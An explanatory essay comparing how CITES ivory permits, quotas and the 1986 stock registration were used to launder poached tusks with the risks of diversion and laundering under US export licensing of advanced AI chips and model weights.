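# Legal ivory stockpiles as cover for illegal trade, and what they suggest for exports of AI chips and model weights

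## How ivory permits and chip export licences work

Ivory traders used the permits and stocks of the legal trade to sell tusks from poached elephants. The United States now licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and for a time it had a similar rule on its books for the files that make up an AI model. Can smugglers abuse these licences in the same way, and where does the comparison fail?

### CITES and the ivory trade

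The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) is a treaty that took effect on 1 July 1975. Member governments, called Parties, agree that listed animals and plants, and goods made from them, may cross a border only with a permit. Nearly every state belongs, with 183 member governments as of June 2019, according to National Geographic. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, which handles CITES permits in the United States, counts about 40,900 listed species.

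The Parties sort these species into three appendices. Appendix I is for species facing extinction, and no government may permit commercial trade in them, though a museum or laboratory can still get a permit. Appendix II, the longest list, is for species that could come to face extinction if trade were not controlled. Commercial trade in them is legal with the right documents. Appendix II also covers species that merely resemble a listed one (US Fish and Wildlife Service 2024), because an inspector who cannot tell two skins apart cannot police the trade in only one of them. Appendix III, which matters little for ivory today, is for species that a single country protects and wants help protecting.

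Each Party appoints two offices. Its Scientific Authority judges whether the trade would harm the species in the wild, and its Management Authority judges whether the goods are lawful and issues the permit. An Appendix I shipment needs an export permit from the country it leaves and an import permit from the country it enters, so two governments consider it before it moves. Under the treaty, an Appendix II shipment needs only the export permit. If the importer later sends the goods to a third country, the importing country's Management Authority issues a re-export certificate confirming that they were imported lawfully. The certificate carries the country of origin and the number of the first permit, but the officer at the third country's border trusts that somebody checked that permit properly.

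Each country's customs and wildlife officers do the checking, helped by standard permit forms. The treaty's Secretariat in Geneva oversees the system and passes information between governments, but it has no officers at the ports. Humane Society International notes that Parties have to enforce CITES through their own legislation. The penalty a trader risks for showing a false permit therefore depends on which country catches them.

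CITES governs trade between countries and leaves sales within a country to national law, so a shop could lawfully sell ivory in a country that barred commercial imports of new tusks. The US Fish and Wildlife Service fact sheet *CITES & Elephants* calls the phrase "global ban" potentially misleading, partly for this reason. The ban also has exceptions for hunting trophies, non-commercial exchanges such as museum loans, and ivory acquired before CITES first listed the African elephant on 26 February 1976.

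African elephants entered Appendix III in 1976, at Ghana's request, and Appendix II the next year. From 1986 exporting countries set annual quotas for raw ivory (whole tusks or cut pieces), and governments could register the stocks that traders already held. In 1989 the Parties voted to move the species to Appendix I, after its numbers had fallen by almost half in a decade, and the listing took effect on 18 January 1990. They returned the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II in 1997, and South Africa's in 2000, with tight limits on ivory. The first three countries sold government stocks to Japan in a one-off sale in 1999, and all four sold stocks to China and Japan in a second one-off sale in 2008. Researchers still disagree about how the second sale affected poaching. China closed its domestic market at the end of 2017.

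The one-off sales had far closer supervision than ordinary shipments. The Parties approved the second sale in 2002 but delayed it for six years, partly to get baseline figures on illegal killing first. Before the ivory left Africa, the Secretariat verified its legal origin, its weight and the number of tusks, and its staff inspected the shipments again on arrival. After that, national authorities controlled the ivory. *Revisiting China's Ivory Markets in 2017* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports that China received 62 tonnes as raw material for its carving industry. China had run its own registration and certification system for carvers and shops since 2004. Its government later decided to end that trade. It announced the closure in December 2016, shut 67 manufacturers and shops by the following March, and gave the remaining 105 until 31 December 2017.

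### AI chips, compute and model weights

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs a huge number of simple calculations at once. Companies link thousands of these chips in data centres to train and run large AI models. The computing power the chips supply is called compute. A company can own the hardware or rent compute over the internet from somebody else's data centre.

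US officials measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of nearly 16,000. Officials can use TPP to set legal limits for chips, but no similar calculation works for tusks.

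Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and the largest models have a trillion or more. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model, and copying the file is no harder than copying any other large file.

Governments control advanced chips because of what the holder can do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that issues and enforces export licences. Its stated concern in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is military and intelligence use: better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, along with cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, following a recent executive order.) The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), reads the aim more broadly,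 as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, including civilian ones. The broader reading fits the rules better, since BIS applies them to Chinese companies in general, not only to those with military customers.

### The US export licence

An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer or country. The applicant, usually the seller, tells BIS what the item is, who is buying it, who will use it and for what. BIS and other agencies then approve the application, often with conditions, or refuse it. For the most sensitive cases BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses the licence unless the applicant can show why it should be granted. In a case-by-case review it starts with no presumption either way.

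A single chip export application can require many disclosures and checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for chips about as powerful as the H200 going from the United States to China. Under this policy, the seller must report the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth and peak power draw, and certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the specifications before the chips leave, though it may test a sample from each batch. The company receiving the chips must screen its own customers and secure its premises, and the application must list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

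BIS has undertaken to routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certificates, but most of what it knows about the buyer comes from the seller, who got it from the buyer. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but it can't determine where the chip will be in a year.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends first on the destination. Advanced chips need one if they are going to China, which is in Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo), to Macau, or to certain other countries that Washington lists as security or missile-proliferation concerns. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, which means sending goods lawfully sold to one buyer or country on to a forbidden one. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the seller files reports. A German or Japanese manufacturer buying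 the same chips for its own use at home needs no licence.

An exporter also needs a licence to send chips to a subsidiary in Frankfurt if the subsidiary's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. This has been the rule since 17 November 2023, but exporters had reason to doubt it because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) folded it into a larger rule in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce the larger rule's new requirements. BIS did not state plainly that the older requirement had applied all along until it issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) on 31 May.

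US law also applies to chips that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design, and the US government claims authority over these chips because the factories rely on American technology.

The rules on chip exports have changed almost every year. BIS released the first broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022 and widened them a year later. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought more foreign-made goods under US control. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it from May 2025 and formally withdrew it, including the control on weights, in November 2026. H200-class sales to China became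 eligible for case-by-case review on 15 January 2026. Since 19 November 2026, chips going to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have also needed a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule.

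Congress may soon put some of this into statute through the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose text dates from 8 December. The bill now includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which together cover chips and chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to pass them within days. Lawmakers had been working on the measures for months, and Beijing had already objected to them in July, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Congress sped them up after a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*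 (2026) attributes the change to new criticism from both parties over whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export law.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would, for at least 18 months, bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200. BIS already presumes that it will deny licences for chips that powerful. In practice, the Act would stop BIS from relaxing that restriction on its own.

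### The two systems side by side

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of ivory permits and chip licences, so the contrasts here are inferences from the rules of each.

| | Ivory under CITES | Advanced AI chips under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the paper | The exporting country; for Appendix I the importing country as well | BIS, after review with other US agencies |
| Which shipments need it | Nearly every border crossing | Those to certain countries, buyers or uses |
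| Who inspects | Customs and wildlife officers at both ends | US customs and a private laboratory before departure; BIS officers abroad where the host government lets them |
| Whose law applies after arrival | The importing country's | The importing country's and, for resale or re-export, American law too |
| Who bears the cost of a false paper | The country that lost the elephants, and the trader if a court convicts | The United States, by its own reckoning, and any exporter it penalises |

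A CITES official has to establish where a tusk came from and whether its owner got it lawfully. The tusk's origin may be hard to prove, but it never changes. A BIS official has to predict who will hold a chip and what they will do with it. Even if the licence is accurate when the chip leaves the United States, the chip can end up with the wrong user a month later because the buyer resells it or the data centre takes on a new customer.

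Washington's remedy is to apply its law to chips even after they leave the United States. BIS controls cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a sale between two companies in Kuala Lumpur can need American permission. CITES has no equivalent, but its wide membership means that officers at nearly every port in the world work under a national law that requires a permit for a tusk, and a tusk without one is suspect. Those officers have no duty to ask for a BIS licence unless their own government has passed a matching rule, and exports to many destinations don't need a licence, so a GPU without papers is usually not suspicious.

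Officials have more reason to check a permit carefully when a false one would harm their own country. An official in a transit country who signs a permit for poached tusks does no harm to that country's elephants, and it may have none. CITES members respond mainly with collective pressure. When Laos and Nigeria missed an October 2014 deadline to submit plans against the illegal ivory trade, CITES asked its members to suspend trade in listed species with both. The United States seems to have more reason to check chip export licences, because it expects to be harmed itself if the chips reach the wrong hands. It can fine an exporter up to about $374,000 per violation, or twice the value of the sale if that is more.

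But much of the checking has to happen in third countries, whose governments, much like those of the ivory transit states, suffer little direct harm from the diversion. To give them a reason to act, BIS warned alongside its November 2026 rule that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export control system.

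## What it means to launder goods through a legal trade

Laundering means making illegal goods look legal by using the legal trade's papers, stocks or sellers. It requires goods that are already illegal and a legal trade in similar goods to imitate. Laundering is one of several offences a border officer may miss when letting a poached tusk or a restricted chip through, and each calls for a different check.

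*Wildlife markets in the presence of laundering* (Moyle, 2017) defines laundering more narrowly, as passing off illegal wildlife products as legal and selling them in legal outlets. The wider definition fits ivory better, because a trader who gets a poached tusk into a government register has already done the important part, even if he then stores it for ten years.

A trader who launders illegal goods doesn't have to hide them. *An Illusion of Legality* (Scotland and Weeden, 2025), a study of wildlife businesses in Colombia and Mexico, points out that launderers can ship protected animals openly and that the payments look like ordinary business. Laundering sometimes deceives the buyer as well. According to *The policy construction of illegal markets* (Paoli and Reuter, 2026), medical research centres that import macaques are assured that the animals were bred in captivity, but poachers often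 took them from the wild.

Nobody has a good figure for how common this is. Scotland and Weeden cite an estimate that between 9% and 77% of "legal" wildlife trade could be illegal, depending on the species and how well the country enforces its rules.

### Smuggling, diversion, theft, bribery and loopholes

Smuggling is moving goods across a border in breach of the law. Under the U.S. Code's *Smuggling goods from the United States* (2019), anyone who knowingly exports goods contrary to a US law or regulation commits the offence, whether or not they conceal anything. A trader who exports a poached tusk on a forged permit is therefore smuggling and laundering at once. The two can also happen one after the other. Traffickers smuggle pangolin scales across borders, for example, and others later launder them into the legal medicine industry's supply.

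Diversion moves goods the other way, from legal to illegal trade. Poached wildlife starts out illegal and then mingles with legal goods, whereas most cigarettes on illegal markets come from lawful factories, as Paoli and Reuter note. Arms trade specialists have studied diversion closely but have not agreed on a definition. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Diversion typology* (2020) treats it as any movement of ammunition "from the legal to the illicit realm". Marsh's *Preventing Diversion* (2019) describes a movement from authorised to unauthorised possession or use. Diversion can happen long after the first sale. *Diversion Analysis Framework* (Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues, 2023) includes weapons misappropriated from storage or passed on years later. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies the same word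 to AI chips.

An important difference between ivory and chips is when they become illegal. A poached tusk is illegal from the moment the elephant dies, whereas every advanced American chip is made legally and can become illegal only later, through theft or a forbidden sale or shipment.

Diversion and laundering are easy to confuse because both can involve false papers. The UN experts' list of diversion methods includes front companies and forged end-user certificates, the documents that name a weapon's final recipient. A forged end-user certificate makes a forbidden sale look permitted, while a laundered tusk's certificate contains false information about the tusk itself.

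The UN experts also count theft from badly guarded stores as diversion. For chips, the narrower sense, which requires a lawful sale first, is more useful. Someone who steals a tusk from a ministry vault has an illegal tusk without papers, much as a poacher does, and must still smuggle or launder it.

Bribery can aid both smuggling and laundering. In an argument reported by National Geographic (2014), Elizabeth Bennett of the Wildlife Conservation Society described officials who take bribes to overlook illegal activity and others who take them to switch or alter CITES permits. Overlooking illegal activity helps smugglers, while altering permits helps launder goods. Bennett concluded that this corruption makes a controlled ivory trade impossible. Phelps, Biggs and Webb (2016), in *Tools and terms for understanding illegal wildlife trade*, list the smuggler, the colluding official and the launderer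 as separate roles, though one person may fill several of them.

Traders who use a gap in the rules without breaking them are not laundering. A 2007 law in Laos protected tigers, elephants and rhinoceroses but allowed trade in the second and later generations bred in captivity, an example that UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, uses in its teaching material. Under that law, a trader who sold a wild tiger as captive-bred was laundering it, but one who sold a genuine second-generation tiger was not, even if the provision was bad for tigers.

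### Six invented cases

A trader who hides a poached tusk inside a hollow log and ships the log with genuine timber papers is smuggling. The papers make the log look lawful, but an officer who finds the tusk will not mistake it for a legal one.

Another trader declares a freshly poached tusk as old stock, meaning ivory he held before the rules changed, and an official enters it in the register. This launders the tusk without moving it. Its papers are now genuine, so an officer who calls the issuing office to verify them will be told they are valid. The 1986 ivory registrations were vulnerable to this kind of laundering.

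A shopkeeper launders ivory when he sells a carving made from poached ivory with the identity card of a different, legal carving, even though the card is authentic. If both carvings are legal and he has merely mixed up the cards, he has at most broken a paperwork rule.

If a distributor sells an AI server to a company in a permitted country and the company ships it on to a forbidden one, that is diversion. The second shipment is also smuggling if it breaches export law. If the company lied about its plans in order to buy the server, the case comes close to laundering, because the lie made a forbidden sale look permitted. "Diversion" is still the better word, since the server came from the lawful trade. Laundering could follow later, for instance if a dealer in the forbidden country gave the server the invoice and serial number of one that BIS had licensed for sale there.

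A Chinese company that rents time on a chip in a Malaysian data centre is not laundering goods, because the chip stays at the location listed in its papers and nobody has passed it off as anything else. The rental may be lawful, or the data centre may have needed a licence to receive its chips. A customer who rents through a shell company hides who is using the chip, which is a different problem from laundering goods.

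Finally, suppose a thief copies a file of model weights and renames it. Whether this is laundering depends on the new name. Calling the file "holiday photos" only hides it, like the tusk in the log. The thief launders it if he gives it the name of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and sells access to it as that model.

### What makes a legal trade good cover

The conditions below are an inference from documented cases, mostly of farmed wildlife. No single study sets them out as a list.

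Laundering works only if legal and illegal items look alike to the person checking them, usually an officer who has a few minutes and no laboratory. Scotland and Weeden's interviewees suspected that dealers in Peru were exporting one species of matamata turtle under the name of a very similar one. If the officer can see the difference, false papers are useless, and the trader has to hide the goods or bribe the officer.

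Laundering is also easier when a document issued for one item can be used for another. A permit for "ten carvings, two kilograms" fits any ten carvings of that weight. Governments can respond by marking the item itself. Since 2007 Colombia has required its caiman farms to remove a particular scale from the tail of every hatchling, which leaves a permanent scar on the skin. Farmers reportedly got around this by cutting the same scale from hatchlings caught in the wild, or by claiming that unscarred skins came from stocks older than the rule. A mark that can't be transferred therefore doesn't end laundering, but it forces launderers to cheat when the item first enters the system, which gives officials fewer places to watch. Any item that gets past them at that point permanently carries a genuine mark.

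Launderers also benefit when nobody compares the quantity exported with the quantity that could have been produced legally. Researchers found that Indonesian reptile farms reported exporting far more than they could breed, which anyone with both figures could have noticed. Where officials do compare the figures, a launderer has to falsify the quantities as well. Owners of Colombian caiman farms allegedly paid technical experts to overstate their stock. The farms got larger export quotas and used wild-caught skins to make up the shortfall.

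The legal trade must be large enough to absorb the illegal goods. Experts estimated in 2016 that about a third of the caiman skins Colombia had exported since 1990, more than four million, came illegally from the wild. This was possible only because the farms themselves produced millions of skins. A breeding facility in Uganda that exported Galápagos iguanas had no large legal trade to hide them in. Ecuador had no formal record of the species ever leaving the country, so every animal was suspect. Heroin has almost no legal trade to launder into, and Paoli and Reuter say the same is now true of ivory, apart from certified antiques. But closing a legal trade could also help poachers, because lawful sellers may take customers away from them. Moyle calls these opposing effects the laundering effect and the competition effect.

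Processing makes laundering easier if officials check the finished product less than the raw material. The Kimberley Process, a certification scheme launched in 2003 to keep rebel groups' diamonds off the market, tracks rough stones from the mine to export and beyond. Paoli and Reuter cite a 2006 review which found that diamonds from rebel groups had fallen from about 15% of the world diamond trade in the 1990s to under 1%. The scheme was probably not the only cause, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002. Its certificates cover only rough diamonds, so a smuggler can escape the check by getting a stone to a willing polisher. American chip rules avoid the equivalent gap on paper, since BIS also restricts products that contain the chips, such as servers.

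Unless an official is in on it, a launderer needs some legal trade and goods that resemble those traded legally. The other conditions mostly determine how much he can launder and at what cost. He also needs a reason to launder. A shop in a country whose police enforce an ivory ban has to make its tusks look legal, but a chip dealer in a country that doesn't enforce American export law may not need to deceive anyone.

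### Checking the books

Those Indonesian farms would have failed a reconciliation, in which an inspector takes the opening stock, adds lawful purchases, subtracts recorded sales and compares the result with what is in the warehouse. Suppose a dealer starts the year with 100 tonnes of registered ivory, makes no lawful purchases and records sales of 20 tonnes. He should have 80 tonnes. If the inspector counts 95, at least 15 tonnes came from outside the legal system.

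The check is only as reliable as the numbers it uses. In each row of this table, the dealer has secretly bought 15 tonnes of poached ivory.

| What the dealer does | Opening stock on the books | Recorded sales | Expected stock | Counted stock | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to hide it | 100 | 20 | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| Sells 15 more tonnes without recording them | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
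| Gets a false count | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Overstated his opening stock by 15 | 115 | 20 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

An unrecorded sale works because only the total stock has to match the records. The dealer can sell 35 tonnes, record 20 and replace the other 15 with poached ivory. An inspector could catch him by examining the buyers' books, but not if the buyers are tourists paying cash. To falsify a count, the dealer might move 15 tonnes to a cousin's warehouse for the day, or pay the inspector to copy down the dealer's own figure. An overstated opening stock is the hardest to undo, because every later calculation starts from the false number and still balances.

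Carving turns some ivory into dust and offcuts, so a workshop can launder poached ivory by understating its losses. If it loses 8 tonnes of legal ivory and declares a loss of 5, it can sell 3 tonnes of carved poached ivory as legal.

Nuclear regulators use the same arithmetic to look for missing material. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* distinguishes between bulk material, where measurement error and processing make some discrepancy normal, and separate items, where any discrepancy calls for an investigation. Ivory dust and chippings are bulk material, while AI chips are items that an inspector can check one by one against a list of serial numbers.

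Laundering leaves a surplus, as in the dealer's warehouse, while diversion leaves a shortage. With chips, an inspector would mainly look for a shortage, such as a data centre that bought 1,000 chips and can show only 900. Neither a surplus nor a shortage proves a crime. Colombia's licensing authority has cited caiman farms for out-of-date stock records, among other faults, and one expert told Scotland and Weeden that it is hard to tell whether such irregularities come from crime or clerical error.

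Counting stock cannot detect the theft of model weights, because a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place and the owner's count does not change.

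## Registering stock of unknown origin: ivory in 1986, and chips already abroad

A stock count needs a reliable starting figure. In 1986 CITES set one for tusks that traders held outside the elephant countries by inviting governments to register them, and it accepted tusks whether or not anyone could show where they came from. The United States has a related problem with AI chips. Chinese companies lawfully bought many of them before each round of tighter export rules, and no public record shows who holds how many.

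### The quota system

The Parties agreed on the quota system in Resolution Conf. 5.12, in Buenos Aires in the spring of 1985, and started it in January 1986. Before then, ivory papers were often a formality. John Caldwell, a trade analyst in Cambridge, reported in an annex to CITES's *Secretariat Report on Operation of the Quota System* (1987) that until April 1985 Japan admitted tusks on certificates of origin that officials very rarely checked. For some months afterwards, ivory still arrived with papers naming Uganda or Rwanda as the source, though few elephants remained in either country.

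Under the new system, a country with wild African elephants decided how many tusks it would export in the coming year and sent the number to the Secretariat by 1 December. If it sent nothing, its quota was zero. Each tusk had to carry a two-letter country code, a serial number, the year and its weight in kilograms. For every shipment the exporting government issued a permit listing those marks and was supposed to send the Secretariat a copy at once. The Secretariat telexed the details to the importing government, which was to admit the shipment only after the Secretariat had confirmed that the permit was genuine. Meanwhile, staff in Cambridge typed the marks into a computer, which compared them with those of every tusk already on file.

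In late 1986 that comparison exposed a Hong Kong trader who had applied for permits to send ivory to Macau under tusk numbers he had already used. Hong Kong cancelled the permits, but the Secretariat had already told Macau they were valid after checking only the permits themselves. If Hong Kong had posted its copies late, the tusks would have entered Macau, and most countries had little legal power over a shipment once it had entered. Other repeated numbers had innocent causes. Two South African provinces issued the same numbers for several hundred tusks, and a trader in Sudan started again from number 1 on each of his five permits.

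The quotas were weak. Only 14 of the 33 countries with elephants set quotas for 1986, totalling 93,133 tusks, and the Secretariat admitted that early figures would be unrealistic because many governments lacked data on their herds and on poaching. Two of the largest quotas were old stock. Somalia's 17,002 tusks lay in a police compound in Mogadishu, where two Secretariat officers inspected them before a Hong Kong trader bought them. They averaged only 3 kilograms, and Caldwell thought their weights gave some support to a rumour that somebody had been replacing large tusks with small ones, which would have kept the count the same. Sudan's 12,971 tusks seemed to be its entire stock until it announced another 21,500 for 1987, also as old stock.

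In 1986, countries with quotas exported 41,482 tusks weighing 188.5 tonnes. The Secretariat estimated that at least 300 tonnes more left Africa illegally, so the quotas covered less than two-fifths of the total.

### The 1986 registration

The quotas dealt with new exports, but traders in places such as Singapore, Hong Kong and Burundi already held large stocks. The United Kingdom, which had chaired the drafting group, set out two options in CITES's *Trade in Ivory from African Elephants* (1985). Under "full registration", governments would count and mark the tusks in their territory, and owners could then trade them. Under a "deadline", only tusks marked in a country with elephants could cross a border after a set date, though owners elsewhere could still sell theirs domestically. British officials warned that letting countries without elephants mark tusks could make laundering easier, and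 that a deadline would cause real difficulty for countries with large stocks. The Parties chose full registration.

Governments had until 1 December 1986 to register ivory stocks. Twelve of them registered 118,884 tusks, nearly three times as many as the quota countries exported that year. Singapore registered 55,819, Hong Kong 28,477 and Burundi 17,848, and the other nine registered 16,740 between them. Burundi had no elephants. According to the Secretariat, all of Burundi's tusks and most of Singapore's had left their countries of origin illegally. If so, at least 38% of all the registered tusks had been exported illegally.

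Much of this stock was recent. Caldwell estimated that traders had built up at least 400 to 500 tonnes in Burundi, Macau, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates over about 18 months. He reported that at least 100 tonnes of Singapore's stock was believed to have arrived recently from Somalia, Burundi and Dubai. Some ivory would have piled up anyway, because Japan's new import law had shut traders out of a major market. But the Parties agreed to the register about 19 months before it closed, and any tusk that reached a willing port in that time could be registered.

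Singapore joined CITES the day before the deadline. Until then, the Secretariat had been asking members to stop all ivory trade with the country, according to *Reduction in Demand for Ivory in Singapore* by Webber, Shepherd and Krishnasamy. Owners quickly sold most of Singapore's registered tusks abroad, mainly to Hong Kong and Japan.

Registration also made the ivory more valuable. Caldwell noted that ivory with legitimate papers was selling for several times the price of ivory without them. The lawyers Philippe Sands and Albert Bedecarré, in *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (1990), put the rise for the suspect stocks at fourfold. Annamiticus' *A Horrible Elephant Déjà Vu* (2016), a campaigning article, alleges that registration earned criminal traders millions of dollars and gave cover to newly poached ivory. Its figure of 359 tonnes matches the stocks of Singapore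 and Burundi combined. Those prices make the profit plausible. The evidence of cover is weaker, at least for whole tusks, because the computer in Cambridge held the numbers of most of Singapore's stock and could catch a number used twice. Carving removed the number, so the computer could not check carved ivory in this way.

### The Secretariat's defence

Critics said that governments should have confiscated the illegal ivory or fined its owners. The Secretariat replied that neither Burundi nor Singapore had legal grounds to do so. Importing ivory without proof of origin had not been an offence in either country before it agreed to follow CITES.

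This was true, and Burundi soon ran into the same obstacle again. The CITES Secretariat's *Ivory Stocks in Burundi and Djibouti* (1989) described a further 56 tonnes in private hands in Burundi. Nobody doubted its illegal origin, but the owners held import licences from the previous government, so the new one could not confiscate it. Still, a right to keep a tusk doesn't include a right to export it. Sands and Bedecarré distinguished lawful acquisition, possession and trade when they defended the later ivory ban against dealers who called it retroactive. (Sands was not neutral, having co-written a legal opinion on the question for the World Wide Fund for Nature, or WWF.) Under Britain's "deadline" option, too, owners would have kept their tusks and lost only the export market. The Secretariat later came round to this view. Its *Trade in African Elephant Specimens*, prepared for a 1997 meeting,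 proposed that governments refuse re-export certificates for goods they knew had been acquired illegally, even if the import had been lawful, unless officials had confiscated them first.

The Secretariat also argued that it had to accept what governments declared, because Resolution Conf. 5.12 did not require owners to show a lawful origin or an original permit number. This seems to describe its powers correctly, though it only moves the responsibility to the Parties. When the ivory was traded, some registered tusks had no country of origin or first permit number to put on a re-export certificate. By 1987 a CITES paper was suggesting "a practical approach" to certificates with those details missing, and importers could no longer treat the omission as a warning sign.

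The Secretariat's best argument was that one registration with a firm deadline would end the excuse of "old stock", which governments could otherwise have used for years to let new illegal ivory into trade. The Parties, it wrote, had known that some of the registered ivory would be illegal, though most had not realised how much, and had accepted it for this reason.

The Secretariat did hold to the deadline. In 1989 Djibouti asked to export 301 tusks whose owners said they had been away in 1986, and the Secretariat answered that only the full conference of the Parties could make an exception. It also said that the new system, Singapore's entry into CITES and tighter controls in Macau had made it harder to move illegal ivory out of Africa.

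Burundi is the main evidence on the other side. In late 1986 a 26-tonne shipment went from there to Singapore through the United Arab Emirates with no CITES documents. This was plain smuggling, which a register of old stock could do little to prevent. Somebody also presented new ivory exports as old stock again, asking a British air freight company to arrange the import of a tonne that Burundi had supposedly confiscated over the previous ten years. The letter appeared to carry the seal of Burundi's customs director. Large-scale illegal trade continued after the deadline, and by 1989 Burundi held about 84 tonnes of confiscated and private ivory, nearly as much as the 89.5 tonnes it had registered. CITES agreed to let the government sell the confiscated part if the money went to conservation. The Secretariat suggested that the government also buy the private part from the traders, for no more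 than they had paid, and export it too. Within three years of the one-time registration, another large illegal stock was close to entering the legal market. The sale failed because the United States and the European Community had decided to ban imports, and nobody bid when Burundi offered the confiscated tusks in June 1989.

Stopping traders from passing off new ivory as old stock could only help if officials also checked permits for new ivory, and many didn't. Exporting governments often failed to send the Secretariat copies of permits, and importing governments admitted shipments without consulting it. Investigators found false, invalid or altered documents for ivory from eight places, including Hong Kong, Zaire and Tanzania. In CITES's *Strengthening of the Ivory Trade Control System* (1989), the Secretariat wrote that punching durable marks into tusks was "often the exception rather than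 the rule". Hong Kong required no CITES papers for carved ivory, so traffickers were also setting up carving workshops in Dubai and Taiwan, and could ship the carvings to Hong Kong without claiming the ivory was old stock.

The Parties banned the trade in October 1989 because elephant numbers had collapsed, and nobody can say how much the registration contributed to that collapse. The registration more clearly left a group of owners who held papers for their ivory and argued that a ban would break their legitimate expectation of being able to sell it. Hong Kong's draft for the conference, *Suggested Amendments to CITES Proposal* (1989), would have kept stocks tradable if they had left their countries of origin under CITES procedures before 9 October 1989. The Parties voted 76 to 11 for a ban without that exemption, but Britain then opted Hong Kong out for six months, and Singapore announced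 that it would apply the ban only to ivory acquired after it joined CITES. The market had collapsed by then, and Hong Kong exported less than nine tonnes. About a quarter of its 474-tonne stock turned out to have no CITES papers, although its officials had earlier said that all of it had come in under CITES procedures.

In 2012 every ivory seller Webber and colleagues interviewed in Singapore said their ivory was old stock. The researchers thought this was mostly true, since few shops still sold ivory and those that did complained of poor sales. They could not check the claim against the official register because the government refused to release the figures.

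### Chips bought before the rules changed

An AI chip that a Chinese company bought before export controls has a cleaner history than a tusk from Burundi, because the seller exported it legally. But the company can use that purchase to explain chips that arrived later.

Nvidia twice designed slower chips for China that were just under the export limits at the time, and the US government later restricted those too. This left several generations of lawful stock in China.

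| Chip | When sales to China first needed a licence | Could a chip in China be lawful old stock? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | August 2022 | Yes |
| H100 | August 2022, before large-scale deliveries | Hardly ever |
| A800 and H800 | October 2023 | Yes |
| H20 | April 2025, though Washington began granting licences that summer | Yes, or a later licensed purchase |

Suppose a laboratory bought 10,000 H800s in early 2023 and kept the invoices. In 2024 a dealer sells it 3,000 more that he smuggled in through another country. If investigators learn that the laboratory uses H800s, it can show them the invoices. Only a count above 10,000 would show that the invoices don't cover every chip, and the laboratory can keep the count at 10,000 by scrapping worn-out chips and replacing them with smuggled ones, much as somebody may have swapped the tusks in Mogadishu.

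The dispute over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how hard such claims are to settle from outside. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek stated that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks of continuous use. A month later Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which it could not have bought lawfully. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated around 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mix of H800s, H100s and H20s. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek disclosed that it also owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work.

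These statements conflict less than they seem to. A published training run shows only the minimum number of chips a company has. DeepSeek could have trained V3 exactly as it described whether it owns thousands of smuggled H100s or none. To do the reconciliation, an outsider would need to know DeepSeek's opening stock, which the company has not published.

Buyers who expect a rule also stock up before it takes effect, which makes the opening stock larger. In August 2023, two months before the October rule, the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. The purchases were lawful, and any buyer worried about its supply would have made them. The US delegation to CITES foresaw this kind of stockpiling in 1985, when it objected to letting traders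 keep selling stock acquired before a species moved to stricter protection. It argued that this would encourage people to stockpile any species under discussion for such a move.

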